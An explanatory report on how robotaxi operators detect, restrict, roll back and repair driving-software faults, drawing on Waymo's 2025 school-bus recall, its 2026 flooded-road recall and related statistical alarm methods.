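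Engineers then have to compare each count with the number of opportunities for the event to occur, known as exposure. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo employees, says the company measures compliance with road rules by events per mile or by success per encounter. Waymo's safety chief said its vehicles safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week (Education Week, 2026). If a fleet illegally passed two buses in a week with 4,000 encounters and 2 million miles of driving, it would have failed once in 2,000 encounters, or once in a million miles. The failure rate per mile is much lower because most miles have no school bus on them.

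The other factor in the ranking is severity. Waymo judges a bug by the worst harm it could plausibly do, its cause, its novelty and its effect on the rest of the system. A near miss with a pedestrian therefore counts as a possible death even though nobody was hurt. The examples below are invented.

| Event | Events last week | Opportunities | Worst plausible harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
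| Waits too long at a green light | 300 | 600,000 | A minor rear-end collision | Repair in a planned release |
| Moves off beside a school bus with its stop arm out | 2 | 4,000 | The death of a child | Engineer on call decides the same day |
| Stops across a fire station's exit | 1 | 500 | A late fire engine | Ban stopping there at once |

The first two events have the same rate, one in 2,000, but nobody should wait for the second to become more common.

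Favarò and colleagues explain that a risk still above "very low" after mitigation becomes an "escalated issue" with a deadline for resolving it. They do not publish the numerical targets, so outsiders cannot check how strict the ranking is.

Ranking is useful only if somebody can act on it. At Waymo, engineers on call around the clock can take all or part of the fleet off the road. A committee from the safety, engineering, product, operations and legal teams reviews incoming reports, and the most serious matters go to a Safety Board of executives. Any Aurora employee can report a danger that might justify grounding the fleet. Werling and colleagues give an example that relies less on judgement at the time. In it, a team reviews every minimal risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet, day and night, and criteria set in advance determine when a cluster in one area requires an immediate shutdown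 there.

### The 2025 school-bus recall

Waymo's best-documented regression involved two pieces of software, each meant to improve its driving. Its vehicles had long had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A driverless release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes classified a taxi that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the taxi drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The older feature had not changed, so a review limited to the code that made the taxi move would have found no changes.

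The table combines Waymo's chronology with outside sources. The Atlanta cases come from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), and the information on the federal investigation comes from NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Inside Waymo | Outside Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| May | | Atlanta's schools begin a list that reaches six cases by 11 November |
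| 19 August | | Austin's school year begins; bus cameras record 19 violations by 14 November |
| Mid-September | The August release reaches most of the fleet | |
| 22 September | Field monitoring catches the first event later linked to the fault | A Waymo taxi drives around a school bus in Atlanta, and the media report it |
| October | Engineers study a rise in such events and find the cause | NHTSA opens an investigation on the 17th |
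| 30 October | The Field Safety Committee approves a hotfix | |
| 5–17 November | The hotfix reaches all affected vehicles in stages | |
| 2 December | The Safety Board decides on a recall | |

Waymo's monitoring caught an event on 22 September in which a taxi slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Nobody issued a citation. NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report about an event on the same date, but neither document establishes that the two events were the same. From that single report, NHTSA inferred that there had probably been other such events, because the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week.

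Outsiders had seen Waymo taxis pass school buses months before the August release, but they could not tell why, because only Waymo had the logs that showed a taxi deciding to get out of a bus's way. Waymo's diagnosis explained only some of the cases outsiders had recorded. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations, so at least seven had another cause or nobody had yet linked them to this fault. The early Atlanta cases happened before the August release, so it cannot have caused them.

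Comparing two independent lists can also give an estimate of how many violations are missing from both. Suppose field monitoring finds 30 violations and bus cameras find 20, with 15 on both lists. Monitoring has caught 15 of the cameras' 20, or 75%. If it catches the same share of all violations, the true total is 30 / 0.75 = 40. The two lists contain 35 different violations between them, so about five are on neither list. The estimate is too low if both methods tend to miss the same events, for example at night.

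Waymo took 38 days from the first event to approve a hotfix and another 18 to finish installing it. Its chronology lists no restriction on driving near school buses during those eight weeks. That is hard to defend by Waymo's own standard of worst plausible harm, which in this case was hitting a child. Waymo's defence is that no collisions occurred and that its vehicles could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus.

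### Violations after the fix

On 20 November, the Austin school district (Austin ISD) told Waymo in its letter *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that five of the 19 violations had happened after Waymo's 5 November letter reassuring it about software updates. In one, a taxi drove past a bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of the taxi was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The five cases show that Waymo reassured the district too early, but they are weak evidence against the hotfix, because the district's last video was from three days before the rollout finished and the taxis may still have had the old software.

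Four days later, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped driving at those hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo announced the recall on 5 December but refused to suspend service. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company said the November update had already made its taxis better than human drivers in these situations.

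The violations continued on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB lists another event on 14 January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports one on 25 March. Old software was not the cause, because every affected vehicle had the update by 17 November. The remote agent's wrong answer caused at least one violation, on 12 January. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Waymo collected data on the district's buses in December, apparently to help its vehicles recognise the buses' signals, so there may also have been a problem with perception.

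Assistant Chief Pickford, a school district police official, complained that "the Waymos were not learning". About 98% of drivers with a stop-arm violation that autumn did not get a second one. The comparison is partly unfair, because Waymo's fleet meets far more school buses than any single driver does. School Bus Fleet also notes that human drivers committed the vast majority of the thousands of stop-arm violations Austin recorded that school year. Pickford still has a point, because Waymo can correct every taxi after one citation if it finds the right cause, while a ticketed driver can correct only their own driving.

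In November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Most of the school districts' published cases are from before then, so NHTSA appears to be using a different list. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. According to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, the company also welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for software that it can keep updating.

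NHTSA and Waymo could both be right. NHTSA's query concerns the November 2025 update, while Waymo's reply concerns its vehicles a year later, after further changes. Schools were open for about 20 weeks between April and early November. At Austin's autumn 2025 rate of 1.5 violations a week, one city would have issued about 30 citations in that time. If the cameras and the police worked as before, a count of zero citations is unlikely to be luck. It would mean that Waymo had largely solved the problem by spring, and would suggest that the recall remedy had not been enough.

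### Setting an alarm for a rising rate

Waymo's engineers found the fault while studying an increase in the rate of events. The difficulty in such work is telling a real increase from a run of bad luck. Suppose a certain event normally happens once a week across the fleet, and the events are independent. The number in any week then follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of $n$ events when the average is $\lambda$:

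$$P(n) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^n}{n!}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the chance of five or more events in a week is 0.37%, so an alarm set at five would go off falsely once every 273 weeks on average, or about every five years. If a faulty release raises the rate to four a week, the chance of five or more becomes 37%, and the alarm takes 2.7 weeks on average to go off.

A company that watches 500 types of event in this way will average 500 × 0.37%, or nearly two, false alarms every week. Engineers who investigate two false alarms a week for months may start to dismiss the real ones. Raising the threshold to seven cuts the false alarms to about two a year across all 500 types, but detecting a fourfold increase then takes nine weeks on average.

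The alarm is also slow to detect smaller changes. If the rate doubles to two events a week, the alarm takes 19 weeks on average to go off, because it treats each week separately. Three events one week, four the next and three the week after would be suspicious together, but no single week reaches the threshold of five.

### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart keeps a running score, so that evidence from several weeks can add up. Each week, the score rises by the number of events $x_t$ and falls by a fixed allowance $k$, but never below zero:

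$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

The alarm goes off when the score reaches a limit $h$. With $k = 2$ and $h = 4$, weekly counts of 2, 3, 4 and 3 give scores of 0, 1, 3 and 4, so the alarm goes off in the fourth week. In normal times, most weeks have fewer than two events, so the score keeps dropping back to zero.

The allowance should lie between the normal rate $\lambda_0$ and the rate that engineers want to detect, $\lambda_1$. For Poisson counts, the best choice is

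$$k = \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_0}{\ln(\lambda_1/\lambda_0)}$$

This gives 2.16 for an increase from one event a week to four, close to the 2 used here, and 1.44 for an increase from one to two. The table compares the two alarms, with the chart starting from a score of zero.

| | Five or more in a week | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms | 5.2 years | 10.3 years |
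| False alarms a week across 500 event types | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Average time to detect a rise to two a week | 19 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Average time to detect a rise to four a week | 2.7 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

The chart raises half as many false alarms and detects a doubling five weeks sooner. It has almost no advantage in detecting the fourfold increase, because that increase soon produces a week with five events.

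Both alarms become unreliable if exposure changes. When a fleet doubles in size, an event that used to happen once a week will happen twice, even if each vehicle drives as safely as before. The simple alarm would then fire falsely every 19 weeks instead of every five years. Engineers can correct the chart by scaling the allowance and the limit with exposure, so that a week with twice as many school bus encounters has an allowance of four. This correction is essential for school buses because encounters drop in the summer holidays and rise again in August. Without it, engineers could mistake the effects of a faulty release at the start of term for the return of the buses.

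The other weak assumption is that events are independent. If ten taxis meet the same badly marked roadworks on one day, they may produce ten events with a single cause and set off the alarm. Counting places instead of events may be better, although a real fault that occurs in only one place still needs attention.

Even a perfect alarm would have shortened the eight weeks only partly. If the rate had risen from one event a week to four when the August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, either alarm would typically have fired in early October. Waymo would still have needed time to find the cause, write the hotfix and install it. To protect children in the meantime, it could have set its taxis to stay stopped for any school bus until a person had checked the scene, or kept them off school bus routes when the buses were running.

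## How is a system built so that it can be restricted, updated or rolled back?

Waymo could keep its taxis off school bus routes at short notice only if its staff could exclude those routes without writing new driving software. Developers have to build in that ability before a fault appears. They also need a way to switch off individual functions, a record of which software version each car runs, and a practised procedure for replacing a bad release.

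### Restrictions that need no new software

The easiest design is to store the ODD as data, separate from the driving software. Before a car accepts a trip, the system checks the route against a map of permitted roads and a list of permitted conditions. An operator can then exclude one street, a route between 7 and 9 a.m., or every fast road near a creek after heavy rain, and send the change to the fleet in minutes.

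Waymo uses similar controls when it approves a release. According to Favarò and colleagues, the company can exclude a condition such as denser fog, cap the fleet's total mileage, and allow fewer miles in some cities than in others. Two cities with the same approved limit for rain can still pose different risks because it rains more in one of them.

Any restriction needs a rule for cars already inside the excluded area. Ordering them all to stop could leave dozens in traffic lanes, so it is usually better to have them leave by a permitted road. Cars that have lost contact are harder to restrict because they can't receive the order. If permission to drive in rain expires after 15 minutes without renewal, a disconnected car will switch to the safer setting by itself, but a network failure will then restrict every car at once.

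Some faults require operators to disable a behaviour instead of closing an area to the vehicles. A function switch turns off one behaviour, such as freeway driving, and leaves the rest of the software running. In the school-bus case, a switch for the feature that moved taxis out of a bus's way would have contained the fault as soon as engineers found the cause. Taxis would have blocked more city buses until the hotfix arrived, but that is a much smaller harm. Switches are easy to add but hard to test, since ten independent switches have 1,024 possible combinations. Developers can test a few combinations thoroughly and block the others.

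The table compares the main levers. The times are rough estimates, except for the hotfix, which uses the 18 days of Waymo's school-bus case.

| Lever | Speed | Reach | Side effects | Cost to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude roads, hours or weather | Minutes to hours | Chosen places and times | Longer routes; no protection if the trigger comes late | Low to moderate |
| Switch off a function | Minutes to hours | One city or the whole fleet | Puts the car in situations the function used to handle | Moderate |
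| Pause a city | Minutes to stop new trips, hours to clear the roads | One city | Strands riders; stuck cars stay where they are | Every trip there |
| Return to the previous version | Hours to days | Every car with the new version | Old faults return | Low if cars switch while parked |
| Hotfix | 18 days | The whole fleet | May cause a regression | Low |

### The flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed, and drove in. WPXI (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek and that crews recovered it four days later.

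Waymo told NHTSA that it restricted all 3,791 affected vehicles the same day. It tightened its weather controls and changed its maps to keep cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. Waymo could identify the vehicles quickly because it owns them all and has a record of the software on each one. On 24 April its Safety Board decided on a recall.

Waymo could act so quickly because it did not change the driving software, but that also left the fault in place. A car that still came upon deep water on a fast road could slow down and drive in, as before. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the regulator, NHTSA, still required an amended report describing the remedy.

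The restrictions proved insufficient on 20 May, exactly a month after Waymo introduced them, when a sudden downpour flooded streets in Atlanta and trapped an empty Waymo car. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before Waymo's own triggers took effect.

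AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a ride in another car by Rachael Knudsen, a video journalist. Her car got stuck three times, and a 20-minute trip took two and a half hours. The car first pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park, so its fallback took it into the hazard it was meant to avoid. It later entered a flooded road at normal speed, and then took the more deeply flooded of two lanes under a bridge. The restrictions may not have covered some of these places, because the recall concerned only faster roads.

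Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about floods not caused by weather, such as those from a burst water main. Weather controls would not help with those. Rain is only a proxy for water on the road, so a lasting repair has to improve how the car judges water ahead and decides when to stop.

After flash flooding in Atlanta, Waymo resorted to the least selective restriction and paused service in five cities (Transport Topics, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). Atlanta reopened about a week later (AJC, *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause*, 2026). San Antonio had been without service since late April. In mid-May, cars were driving there without riders (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026). Driving empty cars lets a company keep testing without risk to passengers,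 though other road users are still exposed.

It is unclear what permanent remedy followed. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on more flood software on 22 May. An outside commentator told Transport Topics that Waymo would need more data on floods, which probably meant a lot of supervised driving. On 18 November heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the water and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended service across the Bay Area (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026).

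Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) mentions a software update after the May recall, but the only update Waymo described in its recall filing was the change to weather controls and maps. The November cars may have had better software, since stopping in a flooded street is safer than driving into a creek. But seven months after the first restrictions, Waymo still had to pause service across a whole city to deal with a flood.

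### Staged rollout and stopping rules

Releasing a repair to every car at once would expose the whole fleet to any new fault in it. Favarò and colleagues say Waymo phases each release across the fleet and in each city according to a plan set in advance, with extra monitoring at the start. The plan should include stopping rules, which specify the results that halt the rollout. If engineers choose these rules after seeing the data, they can too easily explain away bad results.

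The stages work much better for common faults than for rare ones. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and each stage lasts a week. One fault causes an event every 10,000 miles, and another causes one every million miles.

| Share of fleet | Miles in the week | Expected events, common fault | Expected events, rare fault | Chance of seeing the rare fault at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40,000 | 4 | 0.04 | 4% |
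| 5% | 200,000 | 20 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 25% | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 100% | 4,000,000 | 400 | 4 | 98% |

The common fault will almost certainly appear in the first week. The rare one has a 29% chance of not appearing in the first three stages. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the cars with the new version would have to drive a total of 3 million miles, which would take 15 weeks at the 5% stage.

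A stopping rule can use frequent events as an early warning. If the old version brakes hard once every 100 miles, the first 1% of cars should brake hard about 400 times in their first week. A rule that halts the rollout at 460 would rarely stop a good release and would catch a 25% increase about 96% of the time. Bad weather or a street festival could also trigger the rule, but comparing the new version with cars running the old one in the same city and week removes much of that problem. The rule should be stricter for severe events. A single taxi passing a stopped school bus should halt the rollout while engineers find out why.

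Releasing a hotfix slowly leaves the old fault in the cars still waiting for it. If that fault is dangerous, the operator should release the hotfix faster or keep those cars restricted until they receive it.

### When going back is unsafe or impossible

In a common design for rollback, each vehicle has two storage areas for software. The car installs the new version in the spare area while the old one keeps running, then switches over when parked. If the new version fails its start-up checks, the car restarts with the old one. A version can pass these checks and still drive badly, so the operator also needs to be able to order the car back to the old version.

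In October 2021, Tesla rolled back a test version of its driver-assistance software that had caused false collision warnings and needless emergency braking. It withdrew the version within about a day and released a corrected one soon afterwards. The recall covered 11,704 cars. Rollback worked well in this case because the fault was obvious and absent from the previous version.

Going back to an older release would probably not have fixed Waymo's flooded-road fault, because the recall covers systems produced from March 2022 onwards. In the school-bus case, going back to the software from before August 2025 would have removed the fault introduced that month. But Atlanta's schools had recorded violations since May, so the older software also had some fault. Once the hotfix was out, going back to the August release would have restored the August fault.

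Sometimes the old software cannot run at all after an update. If a release changes the map format, the previous version may be unable to read the maps now on the car. Replaced sensors or a changed message format between two onboard computers can cause the same problem. Developers can avoid this by keeping each new format readable by the previous version for at least one release, or by storing the old maps alongside the old software. They should also test the rollback on a few cars with every release, because an untested rollback may fail during an emergency.

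Security measures can also prevent a rollback. An attacker may try to install an old, genuine version because it has a known weakness, so many devices block versions older than the one they run. To keep this protection and still be able to roll back, an operator has to repackage the old software as a new, approved release, which takes longer.

### Cars that belong to their drivers

Restricting, updating or rolling back a system is harder when the maker does not own the cars, as Tesla's largest recall of driver-assistance software shows. In December 2023 the company recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autosteer, a lane-keeping function that requires the driver's supervision, did not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla sent an update with more warnings and checks. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, after crashes in cars that had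 received it. The agency noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

A private owner can postpone an update for weeks or park the car where it has no connection. The maker therefore has to support several versions at once, and it may not know which one a disconnected car is running. A robotaxi company has neither problem, since passengers can't decline an update, and it doesn't have to send recall notices to owners.

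Withdrawing a function from a robotaxi can disrupt service far more than withdrawing one from a private car. If Tesla switches off Autosteer, the owner can still drive to work, but a driverless taxi without its driving system can't be used until somebody collects it. However, the driver of a private car may have come to rely on a function and not notice that it has gone, so the maker should turn it off only while the car is parked and tell the driver before the next trip.

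### UN Regulation 156 and the update channel

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, sets rules for updating vehicle software in countries that apply it. The United States does not apply it, because manufacturers there certify their own vehicles. To get a vehicle type approved under the regulation, a manufacturer needs an audited software update management system. The manufacturer must be able to identify the vehicles an update is for, confirm that the update is compatible with their configuration, and record what changed. An identification number shows which software a vehicle's approved systems are running.

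Before each release, the manufacturer must assess whether the update affects anything the authority has approved, such as braking or steering. If it does, the manufacturer may need a new approval or an extension of the existing one. By contrast, makers of medical AI in the United States can have some changes approved in advance. Owners must be told the purpose of an update and any functions that will be unavailable during installation.

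The regulation also requires a vehicle to return to its previous version, or enter a safe state, if an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway. It does not require a way to undo an update that installs correctly but makes the vehicle drive worse. A manufacturer could comply and still have no way to fix the problem except another update.

The regulation also requires protection of an update's authenticity and integrity. Manufacturers usually use a secret key to add a digital signature to the file, and the vehicle uses the matching public key to check that the file came from the manufacturer and that nobody has altered it. Anyone who steals the secret key could send software to the whole fleet, so a well-designed system requires several keys and keeps some of them offline.

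Restriction commands need the same protection. A forged order to close every road could halt a fleet in traffic, and one to lift a flood restriction could put cars back in danger. Vehicles should therefore check the signatures on maps and settings as well as on software, and reject old commands that someone resends.

### Who can order a restriction

Waymo's on-call engineers and its Field Safety Committee can restrict the fleet without waiting for the Safety Board. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) shows that the committee imposed the freeway restrictions in April and May 2026, weeks before the board decided on a recall. Regulators can intervene too. In November, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

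The company usually acts first because it has the data, but it also loses money whenever it stops service. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, according to WPXI. If those trips were spread evenly over 12 cities, closing one city for a week would lose about 42,000 of them. The loss is certain and appears in the next day's figures, but nobody can point to the crash that a restriction prevented, so it is tempting to wait for a second event or choose the narrowest restriction.

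On 4 April, 16 days before the car ended up in the creek, another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water in San Antonio. The chronology in the recall filing begins on 20 April and does not mention it. A temporary limit on driving near flood-prone roads after the first case would have disrupted little in a city where service had begun only in February. Waymo may have had a good reason to treat that case separately, for example if the road was slower.

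Companies also have strong incentives to pause or restrict service. Cruise lost its permits and then its funding after one crash, of which it gave a misleading account, and a company that expects regulators to step in has a reason to act before they do. Favarò and colleagues say that single events have blocked Waymo releases and restricted active service. Needless pauses also do harm by leaving people without a ride, sometimes in the bad weather that caused the pause.

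An operator can reduce the pressure by making restrictions easier to impose than to lift. One engineer on call should be able to close a road or a city without asking anyone whose targets depend on trip numbers. Reopening should require a second team to confirm that conditions set in advance have been met. For floods, those conditions could include inspecting the streets, because in Atlanta drains stayed blocked and water remained on some roads after the first storm passed.

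## How is a fault traced, repaired and tested before release?

While a restriction limits the harm from a fault, engineers replay the recorded event, find the component whose output went wrong first, look for similar cases in the fleet's logs, choose a repair and test it. Waymo once finished all of this within 16 days of a collision, but another repair took about two years.

### Two quick repairs and a slow one

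On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. A second Waymo car hit the same pickup a few minutes later. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software could wrongly predict the motion of a vehicle towed in this way.

In May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in an alley while pulling over. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions, all necessary for such a collision. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, with no hard road edge around it on the map. The perception software had given it a low "damage score", apparently a rating of how much harm a collision would do. The pole was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

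The slow repair concerned collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 such collisions, none of which injured anyone. NHTSA cited seven of them in May 2024, shortly after opening an inquiry, and Waymo later told the agency about the other nine. Waymo says it had already identified the problem and was working on updates when the inquiry began.

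| | Towed pickup | Utility pole | Chains and gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in the filing | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| First collision | 11 December 2023 | 21 May 2024 | 4 December 2022 |
| Release of the repair begins | 20 December 2023 | 29 May 2024 | 7 November 2024 |
| Whole fleet has the repair | 12 January 2024 | 6 June 2024 | 26 December 2024 |
| Days from first collision to whole fleet | 32 | 16 | 753 |

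The third repair was probably slow partly because it involved several faults. Waymo's filing attributes each collision to either how the software detected the barrier or how it responded, but doesn't specify which. The objects also differ. A thin chain reflects few lidar pulses, an open gate can look like a fence, and a barrier arm moves.

The lack of injuries may also have made the work seem less urgent. That would be a poor reason for delay, because a car that fails to detect one kind of gate might also fail to detect the gate at a level crossing. In its *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), NHTSA complained that several of the incidents it was investigating involved clearly visible objects that a competent driver would avoid.

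Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on 1 May 2025, four months after the last car had received the repair, so the recall did not change how the cars drove. NHTSA closed its inquiry that July and cited the recalls for the pole and the barriers, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

### Finding the first wrong output

Engineers begin by running the recorded sensor data through the software version and map that the car had at the time. If the outputs match those from the road, the engineers can pause the replay at any moment and inspect each component. If the outputs differ, the fault may depend on timing or hardware, and the engineers have to reproduce those conditions first. NHTSA asked Waymo for a similar view of each incident, with video alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users.

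Suppose a car has driven into a chain. If the chain is missing from the software's list of objects, perception failed. If the chain is on the list but the planned path runs through it, the planner failed. If the plan was to stop and the car kept moving, the fault is in the control software or the brakes.

Later components inherit the errors of earlier ones, so engineers should judge each component's output given the input it received. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for testing driving software in simulation, counts a planning error only when the planned path hits an object that perception had detected. It measures control error as the difference between the planned movement and the actual one. Engineers can also correct one component's output by hand and check the next component. For example, if perception missed a chain, they can add it to the object list, and if the planner then stops short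 of the chain, the planner works.

A car's behaviour can suggest where a fault lies before any replay. In July 2025, a Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at a car park, then moved forward at about 2 mph (3 km/h) and touched it, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Because the car had already stopped for the arm, the fault is more likely in how it responded to the arm, or kept track of it after stopping, than in how it first detected it.

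A bug in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, kept a car behind a nearly stationary vehicle although it had room to overtake. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the prediction component had wrongly expected the other vehicle to get in the way, although the planner seemed to be at fault. Developers had written a filter to discard predicted lane changes by nearby vehicles, because these predictions would make the car too timid. The filter also discarded valid predictions, and the software then chose a wrong one from those that remained. The repair added a condition to one line in a component of more than 29,000 lines.

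Zheng and colleagues built a tool that automates this search with language models. It uses the recording to choose the component most likely to be at fault, then compares what the code does with the purpose given in the design documents. On real Apollo bugs, the faulty class (a unit of code) was among the tool's top five suggestions 77.8% of the time.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach on 12 past incidents with Volvo's driverless haulage trucks. Investigations of these trucks often start with a recording of several gigabytes and a brief ticket, which can give a time for the incident that is several minutes off. The person who files the ticket may suggest a cause, and a language model tends to adopt the suggestion. The researchers therefore gave the suggestion to only one of several AI analysts working separately,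 and ranked an explanation higher if more than one analyst reached it.

This system put the faulty file among its top three explanations in 10 of the 12 cases, compared with 8 for a single AI agent with the same tools, a difference that could easily be chance. It cost a median of $8.69 per incident, compared with $0.94 for the single agent, but both amounts are tiny compared with the cost of an engineer's time. More importantly, one human expert accepted at least one of the top three explanations in nine cases, while the other did so in only four. In three cases the system found the right file but neither expert accepted its explanation. An engineer who relies on a wrong explanation may edit the right file in a way that removes the symptom without fixing the fault.

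### Searching the logs for similar cases

A single event rarely shows how far a fault extends. Engineers need scenes with other chains, at other distances and in other light, including scenes the car handled correctly. Such scenes are rare. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched 6.39 million miles of driving logs for unusual situations such as animals on the road, flooded streets and cyclists losing control. Automatic rules and a vision-language model narrowed the logs to 6,888 miles. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those miles, or 0.03% of the total. The resulting public dataset has 4,021 segments in 11 categories.

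*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) describes a way to score rarity without writing a rule for each situation. Software lists the elements in every image and gives each element $e$ a score

$$r(e) = \log\frac{N+\alpha}{n_e+\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of images, $n_e$ is the number that contain the element, and $\alpha$ is a small constant that limits the scores of extremely rare elements. In a million images, with $\alpha = 1$, a chain that appears in 50 scores 9.9 and a car that appears in 800,000 scores 0.2. The image's score is the sum, adjusted so that a long list of common objects does not make an image seem rare.

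Both methods miss whatever the software fails to recognise, as do the triggers that vehicles use for recording, so a search for "chain" may leave out the chains that caused trouble. Engineers can avoid this by searching for places, such as car park entrances on the map, or for jolts that suggest a light collision. *SMc2f* (2026) develops a search that accepts plain-language descriptions, for a challenge with 1,000 logs of 15 seconds each. Such a search makes it easier to try several descriptions of the same event.

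Another risk is searching only for scenes in which the car reacted. *nuReasoning* (2026) has a vision-language model score 30-second clips from 1 to 10, and a scene counts as valuable only if something unusual clearly changed the car's behaviour. This rule sensibly discards odd but irrelevant scenery, but it could also discard the failures engineers are looking for, because a car that drives towards a chain without slowing has not changed its behaviour.

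### Choosing a repair

The utility pole collision needed four conditions at once, so removing any one would have prevented it. Waymo changed two by adding the missing road edges to its map and updating the software to respond better to poles. The map repair is easy to check and has few side effects, but it protects only places that Waymo has mapped correctly. The software repair also works where the map is wrong, but it affects how the car drives everywhere.

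Changing a parameter is quick, but it usually reduces one kind of error while increasing another. Suppose a lower detection threshold raises the share of chains that a car detects from 60% to 95%, but also makes the car stop for a harmless wire or twig once every 2,000 miles. A fleet driving a million miles a week would make 500 needless stops a week. A more selective rule could apply the lower threshold only at entrances to private property, but it wouldn't help the car detect a chain across a public road.

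When the model itself does not recognise something, engineers usually have to retrain it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a cycle in which an AI system called the Critic flags poor driving in the logs. Waymo then generates better responses to the same events, trains the driving model on them, and tests the result in simulation.

Training on more examples of rare events helps less than one might expect. Xu and colleagues trained a simple driving model on their rare scenes, and its score on similar scenes rose from 7.14 to 7.22 out of 10. Retraining can also make a model worse at what it already does well, a problem called forgetting that *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* examines. Adejumo and colleagues' monitor also got worse on unfamiliar scenes after further training. To guard against forgetting, developers usually mix the new examples with a large sample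 of ordinary driving.

### When replay misleads

Replaying a log is a good test of perception because the recorded images do not depend on what the new software decides. Engineers can run the software on every frame that shows a chain and count the detections. But the replay stops being realistic once the repaired car would have acted differently from the recorded one.

Suppose a log shows a taxi driving into a chain at 8 m/s (29 km/h) with a van 12 metres behind it at the same speed. The repaired software brakes at 4 m/s² and stops the taxi in 8 metres. In the replay, the van keeps to its recorded path and hits the taxi from behind 2.5 seconds after the braking begins. A real driver who reacted within a second and braked equally hard would have stopped at least 4 metres short, so the replay shows a collision that the repair would not cause.

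A replay can also make unsafe software look safe, which is the more dangerous error. If a cyclist in the log swerved because the taxi was creeping forward, the cyclist will swerve in the replay even if the new software moves the taxi without warning. The test then shows a safe gap that might not exist on the road. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this kind of testing to stepping into a video in which the traffic ignores you.

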